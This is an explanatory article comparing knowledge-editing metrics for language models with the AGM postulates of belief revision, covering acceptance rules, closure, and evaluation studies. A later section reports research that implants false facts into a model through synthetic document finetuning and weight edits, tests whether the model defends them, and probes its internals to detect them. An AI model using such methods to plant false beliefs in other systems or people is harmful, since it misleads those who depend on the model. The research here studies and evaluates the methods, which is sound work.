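# How knowledge editing metrics compare with the AGM postulates for belief revision

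## What do knowledge editing and AGM belief revision each ask for?

Knowledge editing techniques change what a trained language model outputs about one chosen fact, without retraining the model from scratch. A language model stores facts in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, so nobody can look up a wrong entry and overwrite it as they would in a database. Some of what the model stores is wrong from the start and some goes out of date, so a way to correct it without much computation would be useful.

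Belief revision is an older subject, on the border of philosophy, logic and computer science, that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. Its dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1985. The theory centres on a short list of postulates, which are conditions that any rational change of belief must meet.

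Both fields study much the same problem, which is how a system should change what it already holds when it has to accept a new statement. Editing researchers score the outcome with a handful of metrics, while belief revision theorists judge it by the AGM postulates.

### What an edit is

An edit is a targeted change to a model, usually to its weights, meant to make it hold one stated fact. Most editing research works with facts of the form (s, r, o), where s is the subject, r the relation and o the object. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the form with the Eiffel Tower as subject, "is in" as relation and Paris as object. An edit replaces the object, giving a new triple (s, r, o′). If Rome replaces Paris, the edited model should complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A probe is a question or sentence used to test what the model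 holds before and after the edit.

The example is deliberately false. It has the format of CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The dataset uses false facts that start out with low scores compared to the true ones, because Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) had pointed out in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that earlier tests often used target answers that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it is.

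Some edits add a fact rather than replace one. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inserting a fact the model lacks from modifying one it already has, and adds erasure as a third task. For insertion, it uses facts added to the public database Wikidata after July 2022, which an older model's training data is unlikely to contain.

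Formal statements of the goal tend to be stricter than their authors can really want. Zhang and colleagues write that the edited model must differ from the original on the edited piece of knowledge k and agree with it on every other piece k′. In *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025) let the new answer spread to all paraphrases of the prompt but require the original behaviour everywhere else. Read literally, both definitions forbid the tower's country to change along with its city. An earlier, less strict wording by De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, allows a prediction to change if the input "is influenced by one of the revised facts".

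Salehoof and colleagues sort the methods into four families:

- Locate-then-edit methods look for the layers of the network where a fact seems to sit and compute a small change to the weights there; ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, is a well-known case.
- Hypernetwork methods train a second network to predict the right weight change from the edit request.
- Memory-based methods leave the weights alone and keep new facts in an outside store, from which they retrieve the relevant ones when a question comes in.
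- Neuron-augmented methods also freeze the original weights but add small trainable parts to the network, in some cases one new neuron per edit.

Plain fine-tuning, a few more training steps on the new fact, usually serves as the baseline.

### The four standard metrics

The notation f(x) means the answer the model ranks highest for a prompt x before the edit, and f′(x) means its highest-ranked answer after the edit. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

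Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edit prompt itself:

efficacy = average of 1[f′(x) = o′] over the edit prompts x

The paraphrase score is the same share, taken on rewordings such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is":

paraphrase score = average of 1[f′(x̃) = o′] over the rewordings x̃

Locality is the share of supposedly unrelated probes on which the edit leaves the model's answer unchanged. After the tower edit, "The Louvre is in" should still bring up "Paris" if it did so before:

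locality = average of 1[f′(u) = f(u)] over the unrelated probes u

Portability is the share of probes that the model answers correctly when it has to infer the answer from the edited fact. Asked for the tower's country, the model should now answer "Italy":

portability = average of 1[f′(z) = a] over the probes z, where a is the correct answer to z

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the last and newest metric, arguing that rewordings alone are a weak test of whether a model has absorbed new knowledge. A survey from the same year, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), defines the metric formally. Suppose the model already has a fact linking the old object to something else (Paris, country, France) and a matching fact for the new object (Rome, country, Italy). Changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome then also requires changing its country from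 France to Italy. The survey also includes reversed relations, in which the tester names the object and asks for the subject.

*EAMET* (2025) describes three kinds of portability prompt: those that call the subject by an alias, those that need reasoning, and those about other facts that the edit should change. Its formula compares every answer with the new object o′. This works for an alias prompt, where the answer is still "Rome", but a question about the country has a different correct answer, so the formula above gives each probe its own a.

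Efficacy and locality are each measured in more than one way. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success if P(o′) > P(o), that is, if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" after the prompt, even if "Rome" is not its top answer. Their locality measure tests whether "Paris" remains more probable than "Rome" for nearby subjects of which the old object is true, such as the Louvre.

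Other work measures locality as accuracy, the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. Meng and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions correctly on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and that the figure was the same after editing with ROME. Under the formula above, an untouched model scores 100 percent whether its answers are right or wrong, so a score of 24.2 percent would mean that the edit had badly damaged the model. Accuracy can also miss changes, because it stays the same if as many answers turn from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

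Benchmarks also differ in how they choose unrelated probes. Some draw them at random from a large pool of facts. Meng and colleagues found this too insensitive, since damage is most likely to show on neighbouring subjects, so CounterFact has ten neighbourhood prompts for each record. Zhang and colleagues also probe other attributes of the edited subject, which for the tower would include its height or architect.

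Metric names still vary from paper to paper. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) lists rewrite accuracy, rephrase accuracy, locality, portability and fluency (a check for repetitive text) as the standard metrics. The table compares the main names. A dash means that the work has no such measure among its general metrics.

| Metric | De Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Hase and colleagues, 2021 | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Salehoof and colleagues, 2025 | Datta and colleagues, 2026 |
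|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | success rate | update success rate (main input) | efficacy score | reliability | rewrite accuracy |
| Paraphrase score | equivalence accuracy | update success rate (paraphrase) | paraphrase score | generality | rephrase accuracy |
| Locality | retain accuracy | retain rate | neighborhood score | locality | locality |
| Portability | – | update success rate (entailed data) | – | – | portability |

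"Specificity" is another common word for locality, and "edit success" can mean efficacy alone or, in Zhang and colleagues, efficacy and the paraphrase score together. Some words have changed their meaning. De Cao and colleagues used "generality" to mean that a method works on models nobody had prepared for editing, and "reliability" to mean that it changes a fact without disturbing the rest. "Consistency" is the most confusing of these words. De Cao and colleagues used it for agreement across paraphrases, and Meng and colleagues used it for the similarity between generated text and reference texts about subjects that share the new property. In AGM, it means freedom from contradiction.

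An editing method can score high on one metric and low on another, which is why papers report several. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on CounterFact edits, efficacy reached 100 percent and the paraphrase score 96.6 percent, but the neighborhood score fell from 83.0 to 10.3 because the model had learned to give the new answer nearly everywhere. ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 on the same three metrics. Portability tends to be lower than the other scores, even for good editors. On counterfactual Wikidata edits to Llama2-7b-chat, Zhang and colleagues measured an edit success of 98.57 percent for ROME and a portability of 55.92.

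### Belief sets, expansion and revision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, last updated July 2026) describes the state of AGM's idealised agent as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. No real person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as the sentences an agent is committed to believing. For example, someone who accepts that the Louvre is in Paris and that Paris is in France is committed to the Louvre being in France, even if she has never thought about it.

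The symbol Cn stands for the operation that adds to a set of sentences all their logical consequences. A set K is a belief set exactly when K = Cn(K), so that applying the operation adds nothing new. The simplest change is expansion, K+p, which adds a sentence p together with whatever now follows and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Expansion causes a problem if K already contains ¬p, the negation of p, because the result then contains both p and ¬p. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the agent is committed to every sentence.

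Revision, K∗p, is the operation meant for this case. It accepts p and gives up the sentences that must be removed to keep the result consistent. The standard construction first removes ¬p from K, along with enough other sentences that ¬p no longer follows, and then expands by p. Removal by itself is a third operation, called contraction, and it looks like the natural counterpart of erasing a fact from a model.

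Six basic postulates govern revision:

- **Closure:** K∗p = Cn(K∗p). The revised set contains everything that follows from it, so it is again a belief set.
- **Success:** p ∈ K∗p. The agent accepts the new sentence.
- **Inclusion:** K∗p ⊆ K+p. Revision brings in nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and what follows from them together.
- **Vacuity:** if ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p. If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the agent simply adds it and keeps everything.
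- **Consistency:** if p is consistent, then K∗p is consistent. Unless the new sentence contradicts itself, the agent must not end up with a contradiction.
- **Extensionality:** if p and q are logically equivalent, then K∗p = K∗q. Only the content of the new sentence matters; in the gloss that Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, gives, syntax is irrelevant to revision.

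Two supplementary postulates concern revision by conjunctions. Some papers, including *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), give Vacuity in a weaker form, which requires only that K+p be part of K∗p when p does not conflict with K. Inclusion requires that K∗p be part of K+p, so the two versions of Vacuity are equivalent when Inclusion holds.

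Lists of the postulates often leave out closure because a writer who has introduced K∗p as a belief set has already assumed it in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia, Freund and Lehmann, and Almeida and Casals all include it as the first of the six. The other five do not imply it. Suppose K contains ¬p, and revising by p yields only p and its logical equivalents. Success, inclusion, consistency and extensionality all hold, and vacuity does not apply because p conflicts with K. But if p is "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it follows that the tower is in Rome or in Oslo, and the result lacks that sentence. Only closure rules out such a result. Closure matters for language models because they have no built-in guarantee of drawing the consequences of what they hold.

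More than one way of revising K by p can satisfy the postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a theorem that describes the whole range they allow. The construction starts with all the largest subsets of K from which ¬p does not follow. A selection function picks the best of these, and the revision keeps the sentences that all the picked subsets share, then expands by p. An operation satisfies the six postulates if and only if it can be constructed this way. The selection function determines which subsets count as best, so two agents with the same beliefs can revise differently and both be rational by AGM's standards.

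The postulates constrain the result, K∗p, but not how an agent gets there from K, which is why Almeida and Casals compare the operations to black boxes. In principle, one can therefore hold a weight change and an external memory to the same six conditions.

Freund and Lehmann list some assumptions behind AGM revision. The new sentence takes precedence over the old beliefs, and the agent keeps as many of those as possible. The world stays the same, and only the agent's information about it changes. Responding to a change in the world is a different operation, called update. Editing requests seldom specify which kind of change is meant. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might correct a mistake about where the tower has always been, in which case AGM applies, or it might report that somebody has moved the tower, which is a case for update.

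The postulates are also norms, and people break them. Camargo's view is that everyday counterexamples show only that the revisions in question were irrational.

### Two edits to test them on

Two small examples are enough to show the postulates at work. For the first, take a model that holds the following statements and whatever follows from them:

- The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
- The Louvre is in Paris.
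- Paris is in France, and Rome is in Italy.
- Whatever is in a city is in that city's country.
- Whoever was born in a city was born in that city's country.
- No building is in two cities or in two countries.

Now let p be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". This is a conflicting edit, meaning that ¬p ∈ K. Freund and Lehmann call such a revision severe. The conflict depends on both the first statement, that the tower is in Paris, and the last, that no building is in two cities.

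Expansion would make the belief set inconsistent, so the agent must give up some belief. The obvious course is to give up "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and with it "The Eiffel Tower is in France", which followed from it. If the other statements stay, closure adds that the tower is in Italy and that it is not in France. The belief about the Louvre's location does not change. The six postulates also permit a stranger outcome, in which the agent still believes the tower is in Paris, accepts that it is also in Rome, and gives up the rule about buildings and cities. Most people would think this a poor choice, but ruling it out requires a selection function that ranks the rule above the belief that the tower is in Paris.

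The second example adds p, "Marta Veld was born in Rome", where Marta Veld is an invented person about whom the model has no beliefs. The edit is non-conflicting because ¬p ∉ K, and Freund and Lehmann would call it a mild revision. Inclusion and vacuity therefore determine the result completely, as K∗p = K+p. Every old belief stays. The new beliefs are that she was born in Rome, that she was born in Italy, and whatever else follows logically. Nothing follows about her profession or year of birth, so no new belief about either may appear.

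With an actual model, one would first have to establish that it holds nothing about her, since a language model will produce a birthplace for almost any name. Establishing this requires an acceptance rule, which determines from a model's outputs or probabilities whether the model holds, rejects or leaves open a statement.

### How editing came to describe itself as belief revision

Knowledge editing began as a practical problem. Salehoof and colleagues trace it to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and others, and when De Cao and colleagues defined the task in 2021, they wanted to fix "bugs" in a model without expensive retraining. Their goal, that the model's output reflect "a revised collection of facts", is worded much like belief revision. Their method is similar too, since their editor learns to produce the new answer under a constraint that limits how far the model's other predictions may move.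 ROME solves a similar problem inside a single layer, where the new association must hold exactly and stored ones must be disturbed as little as possible. AGM is also guided by the idea of accepting the new item and otherwise changing little, though it measures the change in sentences, while these methods measure it in predictions or in the contents of a layer.

Later in 2021, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues explicitly described editing as updating a model's beliefs. They preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on a traditional view, must be true and justified, which is harder to claim of a language model. They borrowed a modest notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to raccoons. Along with the new term, they introduced two scores. The first tests whether a model accepts entailed statements. For example, if it accepts that a viper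 is a vertebrate, it should also accept that a viper has a brain. The second checks that similar but logically independent statements, such as "a viper is venomous", stay unchanged.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) made the connection explicit in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, writing that model editing is "essentially belief revision" and therefore inherits problems philosophers have worked on for decades. They credit De Cao and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, and a 2022 paper by Mitchell and others with the view that a model should stay logically consistent when it takes in new information. That reads a good deal into at least the first two papers, whose consistency measures concern paraphrases and text similarity.

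The 2024 paper summarises AGM but does not use its postulates as a standard, because AGM handles only full belief, where an agent either believes a sentence or does not. It turns instead to Bayesian probability, which allows for degrees of belief. For example, in 2021 the statement that a viper is venomous counted as independent of the statement that it is a vertebrate, and the two are logically independent. The 2024 paper points out that learning that an animal is a vertebrate should still shift one's confidence that it is venomous, by an amount that is hard to specify.

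Published work already links the two fields in general terms, but none seems to compare the editing metrics with the AGM postulates one by one. Such a comparison has to start from the definitions on each side. It then has to determine which of the six postulates an edited model satisfies by scoring well on efficacy, paraphrases, locality and portability, which it could still violate, and how much of what the metrics reward goes beyond AGM's requirements.

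## Does a high efficacy score show that the success postulate holds?

Testing the success postulate, p ∈ K∗p, on a language model requires an acceptance rule. A tester sees only the model's answers and probabilities, not the sentences in K, and uses the rule to decide whether those outputs amount to holding p. Efficacy, the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer, looks like the postulate's direct counterpart, but editing papers use several acceptance rules, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

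### Four acceptance rules

Suppose an edit was meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and a tester gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". At least four rules are available:

- Comparison: the model holds p if "Rome" is more probable than "Paris". This is the rule behind the efficacy score that Meng and colleagues use on CounterFact.
- Top answer: the model holds p if "Rome" is the most probable answer of all. Meng and colleagues use this rule on zsRE, and it remains a common definition. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, define reliability as the edited model's output being equal to the new object.
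- Threshold: the model holds p if the probability of "Rome" reaches some fixed value, such as 0.9.
- Judgement: the model holds p if it answers yes to "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?"

The table applies the rules to four edited models with invented probabilities. "Best rival" is the most probable continuation other than the two cities.

| Model | P(Rome) | P(Paris) | Best rival | P(yes) | Comparison | Top answer | Threshold 0.9 | Judgement |
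|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | held | not held | not held | not held |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | held | held | not held | held |
| C | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | held | held | held | not held |
| D | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 | not held | not held | not held | held |

Under the comparison rule, the edit to Model A counts as a full success because 0.02 is more than 0.01, although the model would continue with something other than "Rome" 98 times in 100. An edit can also pass by making the old answer less likely without making the new one more likely. Some methods suppress the old answer on purpose. For example, LightEdit, by Jung and colleagues, puts the new fact into the prompt and also lowers the probability of the old answer's first token (a token is the word or word fragment a model produces in one step).

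A rule from philosophy sounds similar to the comparison rule but is much stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Weatherson (2005) would have an agent believe a statement if and only if she thinks it more likely to be true than false. To believe that the tower is in Rome, she would have to give Rome a probability above 0.5, making it more likely than Paris, London and everywhere else combined. The comparison rule only requires Rome to be more likely than Paris.

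The efficacy score doesn't measure how far apart the two probabilities are, but Meng and colleagues also report the average gap. On GPT-2 XL, the hypernetwork method MEND has an efficacy score of 99.1 percent and ROME has 100 percent, while the average gap is 70.9 percentage points for MEND and 97.9 for ROME. If every MEND edit had raised the new answer's probability to at least 0.9, the old answer's could have been at most 0.1, and the average gap would have been at least 80 points. Some of the edits that count as successes must therefore have left the new answer below a threshold of 0.9.

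When each answer is a single token, the first three rules can be ordered by strictness. An answer with a probability of 0.9 is always the top answer, and the top answer is always more probable than the old one, so a stricter rule never gives a higher efficacy score. The judgement rule doesn't fit into this order. Model C completes the sentence with "Rome" but answers "no" when asked whether the statement is true. Model D does the reverse, perhaps because it answers "yes" to most questions.

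Thresholds also have a weakness, because a next-word probability measures only one wording of an answer. Model A's most probable alternative to "Rome" might be "the", as the start of "the Italian capital". The model would then be more confident about Rome than 0.02 suggests. A threshold makes sense only if the prompt leaves few ways to phrase the answer or the tester adds up the probabilities of all of them.

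### Held, rejected or left open

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent can believe a statement, believe its negation, or suspend judgement about it. In AGM's notation, these attitudes correspond to p ∈ K, ¬p ∈ K, or neither.

The comparison rule cannot represent the third attitude, because it always counts the model as holding either the new answer or the old one unless there is an exact tie. By this rule, the unedited GPT-2 XL held 22.2 percent of CounterFact's false statements, and the unedited GPT-J held 16.3 percent. It is hard to believe that GPT-2 XL was committed to that many made-up falsehoods, and in many of these cases it probably had no view. The rule does not apply to Marta Veld, the invented person from the second example, because there is no old answer to compare with. The top-answer rule does apply, but it counts the model's best guess at her birthplace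 as a belief, however weak the guess is.

A tester can extend the other two rules to three outcomes. With a threshold of 0.9, the model holds p if the probability of p reaches 0.9, rejects p if the probability of ¬p reaches 0.9, and otherwise leaves p open. With the judgement rule, the tester asks about p and ¬p separately. The model holds p if it says yes to p and no to ¬p, rejects p if it says no to p and yes to ¬p, and leaves p open if it says no to both. If it says yes to both, it affirms a contradiction, which the tester should record separately and not count as a success.

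Testing the success postulate only requires checking whether the model holds p after the edit, but distinguishing a model that rejects p from one that leaves it open helps to explain a failure. The standard construction of K∗p first removes ¬p and then adds p. If the model still rejects p after the edit, neither step has worked. If it now leaves p open, only the first step has worked, which is roughly what an eraser would have achieved. The tester also needs all three outcomes before the edit, because an edit is conflicting only if the model rejects p beforehand, not if it leaves p open.

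Evaluations often leave out cases where the model commits to neither the new fact nor the old one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses a second language model to judge whether an edited model's answers fit the implanted false fact or the true one, and discards ambiguous answers. If 40 out of 100 answers fit the false fact, 10 fit the truth and 50 are ambiguous, the score is 80 percent, although only 40 percent of all the answers fit the false fact. The share left out can also differ between models. On open-ended questions about events after the training data ends, the paper's fine-tuned model declined to answer about 20 percent of the time and the unedited model about 50 percent, and both were scored only on the answers they gave.

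### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

The threshold rule resembles the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, that it is rational to believe a statement exactly when it is rational to have sufficiently high confidence in it. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, notes that there is little agreement about what counts as sufficient, beyond a value between 0.5 and 1. Any value below 1 conflicts with the closure postulate.

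The usual demonstration is the lottery paradox, for which *Against Belief Closure* cites Kyburg (1961). A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so an agent with a threshold of 0.99 believes of each ticket that it will lose. Closure requires her to believe the conjunction as well, that every ticket will lose. But this has a probability of zero, and it contradicts her knowledge that one ticket will win. She must either believe a contradiction or fail to believe something that follows from her beliefs. A higher threshold does not help, since the same argument works with more tickets.

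Closure can fail with far fewer than 1,000 statements. Silva gives the example of twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each, whose conjunction has a probability of about 0.28. If the threshold is also 0.9, two such claims are enough, because their conjunction has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The same thing can happen with a single edit. Suppose an edited model gives a probability of 0.9 to the tower being in Rome, 0.95 to Rome being in Italy, and 1 to the rule that whatever is in a city is in that city's country. The probability that the tower is in Italy could then be as low as 0.9 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A model with coherent probabilities could therefore accept both premises and leave the conclusion undecided. This would be a result of the acceptance rule rather than a failure of reasoning.

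Silva describes several ways to avoid the problem. A common one is to give up the principle that believing two statements commits you to their conjunction, but then the statements a model accepts would no longer form a belief set in AGM's sense. Another is to raise the threshold to 1, but language models normally give every token some probability, so no answer would reach it. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has developed a version of the Lockean approach intended to keep closure, consistency and probabilities together. Others hold that belief and confidence are different attitudes, in which case looking for the right threshold is misguided.

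Success can still be tested despite the paradox, because it concerns one sentence at a time. The problem arises when a tester uses the same threshold to check what follows from that sentence. The top-answer and judgement rules have the same problem, because a sensible model would predict "lose" for each ticket and still classify as false the claim that all of them will lose.

### What realistic scoring does to efficacy

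In practice, efficacy scores depend on many choices besides the acceptance rule. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the QAEdit benchmark from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. When they scored the edited model the way question-answering systems are normally scored, the methods had corrected 38.5 percent of these answers on average, whereas editing papers usually report around 96 percent.

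The new questions account for little of the difference. Across three models, average reliability on zsRE was 95.6 percent under the scoring that editing papers use and 43.8 percent under realistic scoring. The same change in scoring lowered it from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact and from 95.6 to 38.9 percent on QAEdit.

The two scoring methods differ in four ways. Editing papers commonly present the bare edit prompt, while the realistic test puts task instructions in front of it. Editing papers also use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it answers. For example, one QAEdit item asks whom Grete Stern married, and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". If the model starts with the wrong name, the tester substitutes "Horacio" and checks whether "Coppola" comes next. A model that would never have started with "Horacio" can get partial credit this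 way. Editing papers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and count the share of matching tokens. The realistic test lets the model write until it stops, and a second language model judges whether the answer is right.

Yang and colleagues also varied these choices separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. The table arranges their results so that each row adds one more change. Scores are percentages. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules.

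| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model generates freely | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| A language model judges the answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Model decides where to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Task instructions come first | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

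By far the largest drop in scores comes from letting the model decide where to stop. The paper puts much of the blame on teacher forcing, but removing it lowers most methods' scores only a little when the model is given the bare edit prompt. The effect is larger when instructions come first, where free generation lowers ROME from 93.0 to 85.1 percent and WISE from 83.8 to 59.2 percent.

Not all of that drop counts against the success postulate. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of fault in the extra text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. The repetition is a fault, but it hardly shows that the model failed to accept that Röntgen won. Another model named Mary Kom in answer to a question about India's parliament and went on to discuss her boxing, which is irrelevant but does not contradict the answer. A third,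 edited to say that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Only this last kind of fault suggests that the model does not hold p. A test of success would have to count such cases separately, while a test of whether the model is useful for answering questions can treat all three as faults.

Making many edits in sequence lowers the scores further. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, FT-M had an average realistic score of 40.5 percent, and the other methods averaged only about 3 percent. In a smaller trial with five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well at first but less well as later batches followed. Success concerns only the revision by p, so this later decline doesn't violate it. If a later edit to q conflicts with nothing the model holds, losing p violates vacuity, under which the model should have kept p. Yang and colleagues also observed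 that later edits were weak when first made, which is a failure of success.

The ranking of editors can also depend on the scoring method. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) applies three methods to the same edited models. The first compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. The second measures the share of the target's tokens that are the model's top choice, so three correct tokens out of four score 0.75. The third generates 20 tokens and checks whether they contain the target. The table gives the results in percent for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits at a time. The in-context editor puts the new facts into the prompt, the retriever puts in only the four that best fit the question, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters.

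| Scoring | In-context | Retriever | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with old answer | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Top choice, token by token | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Target appears in generated text | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under the comparison rule and last under the top-choice rule. The scores average over all of the benchmark's test prompts, including rewordings and questions about neighbouring subjects, so they do not measure efficacy alone. They still undermine any claim that one editor satisfies success more often than another, unless the claim specifies the acceptance rule.

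Looking for the target in generated text is closer to how people use a model, but the target can appear in a statement that doesn't answer the prompt. One test prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the target was "Rome". The model wrote about his career in the Italian parliament and then, in a new paragraph, that he was born in Rome, which string matching counted as correct. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches become more common once the text runs past about 30 tokens. A fairly strong language model's judgments matched those of the human raters on 95.5 percent of the CounterFact examples, compared with 91.7 percent for string matching.

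### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model might give the new answer under every one of these rules and drop it as soon as somebody objects. Slocum and colleagues call the relevant property belief depth and tested it with 24 false facts. These ranged in plausibility from claims about recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

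They used three methods to implant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), AlphaEdit (a recent locate-then-edit method), and synthetic document finetuning. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

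They then challenged the models on the implanted facts. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models had readily used the implanted facts in practical tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The models trained on documents mostly kept the facts and sometimes defended them, except for the most absurd ones. Letting a trained model reason for longer made almost no difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens.

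It is less clear that tests of whether a model keeps an implanted fact when challenged are tests of success. AGM represents how firmly an agent holds a sentence in its belief set K only through the ranking that determines which sentences are given up first in a conflict. Suppose a model has been edited to accept p, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and an opponent argues that it does not. The opponent is offering new information, ¬p. If the model treats ¬p as an input for revision and accepts it, it satisfies the success postulate a second time. The postulate gives no reason to prefer a model that keeps p to one that gives it up. This follows from the definitions. Slocum and colleagues do not claim it, since they set out to measure whether implanted facts behave like knowledge from ordinary training.

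The request to find an error, however, contains no argument against p. One model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had received no new information about gravity between the two tasks. Much as with models C and D above, whether it satisfies the success postulate depends on whether the tester looks at how it solves problems or at whether it labels the statement true or false.

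Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with probes, which here means simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. For both prompting and document training, these classifiers mostly labelled the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter classifier, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones from document training. The researchers caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, because synthetic documents leave other traces, such as an unusual number of words that express surprise. Such internal evidence can support an acceptance rule but cannot yet replace one, since the prompted models passed the first test and still abandoned the implanted facts when challenged.

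### Whose belief, and where to look for it

All these rules assume that there is something there to find. In their 2024 paper, Hase and colleagues question this in two ways.

Their first doubt is whether a language model is a single agent. It learned from text by countless authors who disagree with each other, and on one view it is a simulator that imitates whichever author the context suggests. Beliefs would then belong to the imitated characters. An edit doesn't specify which character's beliefs should change, which could be one reason edits fail to carry over from one context to another. On another view, a model resembles a database, which stores what people put into it and doesn't aim to be truthful or consistent, so any contradictions would be the fault of the people who built it.

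Hase and colleagues do not settle on either view. They point out that training on human feedback pushes models at least somewhat towards truthful and consistent answers, which might be enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. But nobody knows how far the process goes. When an edit fails to generalise, the cause could be the editing method, a limited ability to stay consistent, or the model's imitation of its training text. These causes are hard to tell apart. For example, when Yang and colleagues added task instructions to the edit prompt, GRACE's score fell from 99.8 to 41.2 percent, even with teacher forcing. The researchers attribute the drop to GRACE's weak generalisation, but the instructions could also have brought out a different character.

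The second doubt is whether a model's credence, or degree of belief, lies in the probabilities it assigns or in the confidence it states. A model can express 80 percent confidence that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter* in two ways. It can give the title a probability of 0.8, or it can be certain to write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An editor who wants to raise the confidence to 95 percent has to choose which to change. Raising the probability of the title may leave the stated confidence unchanged. Making the sentence with the "80%" certain also makes the title certain, so the model will look overconfident to anyone who checks only probabilities. Human feedback may have moved models from the first way towards the second, but Hase and colleagues say they cannot tell how far. The comparison, top-answer and threshold rules all use probabilities, while judges and yes-or-no questions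 rely on the model's words, so choosing a rule also means choosing which of the two to treat as credence.

One can avoid both doubts by treating the "belief set" as only a record of answers. Let R be the set of statements that a model accepts under a fixed acceptance rule, list of probes and context. Success then means that p is in R after the edit, which anyone can check. Testers can check consistency and the before-and-after comparisons in inclusion and vacuity in the same way, within the limits of the probes. They also have to test closure, because R contains only the statements the model actually accepted and may not include their consequences. A tester could work out the consequences herself and study Cn(R), but this set satisfies closure automatically, so its closure is not evidence about the model's own inferences.

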